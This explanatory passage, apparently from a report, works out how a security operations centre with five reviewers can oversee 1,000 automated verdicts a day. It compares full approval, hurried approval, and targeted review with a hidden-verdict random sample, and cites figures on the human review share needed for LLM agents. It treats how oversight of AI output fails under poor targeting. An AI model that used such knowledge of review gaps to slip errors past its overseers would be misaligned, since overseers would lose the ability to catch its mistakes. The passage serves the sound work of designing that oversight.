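Suppose an organization receives 1,000 items a day, and a proper review takes six minutes. Having a human approve every item would take 100 hours of work a day. Five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews can handle 300 items. The organization would need 17 reviewers to handle all 1,000.

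With only five, it would either add 700 items to the backlog every day or cut each review to 1.8 minutes. A backlog is especially dangerous in a SOC because attackers take an average of 48 minutes to spread from the first computer they break into, according to an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that the SANS Institute cites.

The organization could instead divide the 300 reviews as follows:

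- 200 for items that are high-stakes or that the software is unsure about
- 60 for a random sample of the other 800, with the software's verdict hidden until the reviewer decides
- 40 for complaints and second opinions on disputed cases

Suppose the software gets 30 of the 1,000 items wrong, and reviewers correct 90% of the mistakes they see when they have six minutes. Good targeting puts 18 of the 30 mistakes among the 200 selected items, while targeting no better than chance puts only six there. The table assumes that hurried reviewers correct half of the mistakes they see, and it leaves out mistakes found through complaints.

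| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected (of 30) |
|---|---|
| 17 reviewers approve everything | 27 |
| Five reviewers approve everything in a hurry | 15 |
| Five reviewers, good targeting and a random sample | 17 |
| Five reviewers, poor targeting and a random sample | 7 |

The mix is slightly better than hurried approval if the targeting is good, but much worse if it is poor. The organization cannot tell from the targeted reviews alone whether the targeting is good. Over 20 working days, the random sample would cover 1,200 items. Reviewers would find about 16 mistakes in it if the targeting were good and about 32 if it were poor, a large enough difference to notice.

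The sample would be much less useful for very rare mistakes, such as missed attacks, so a SOC would also need to stage attacks.

Small differences between systems can decide whether a team has enough reviewers for its plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 items a day, that would be 392 or 296 reviews, and five reviewers could manage only the 296.
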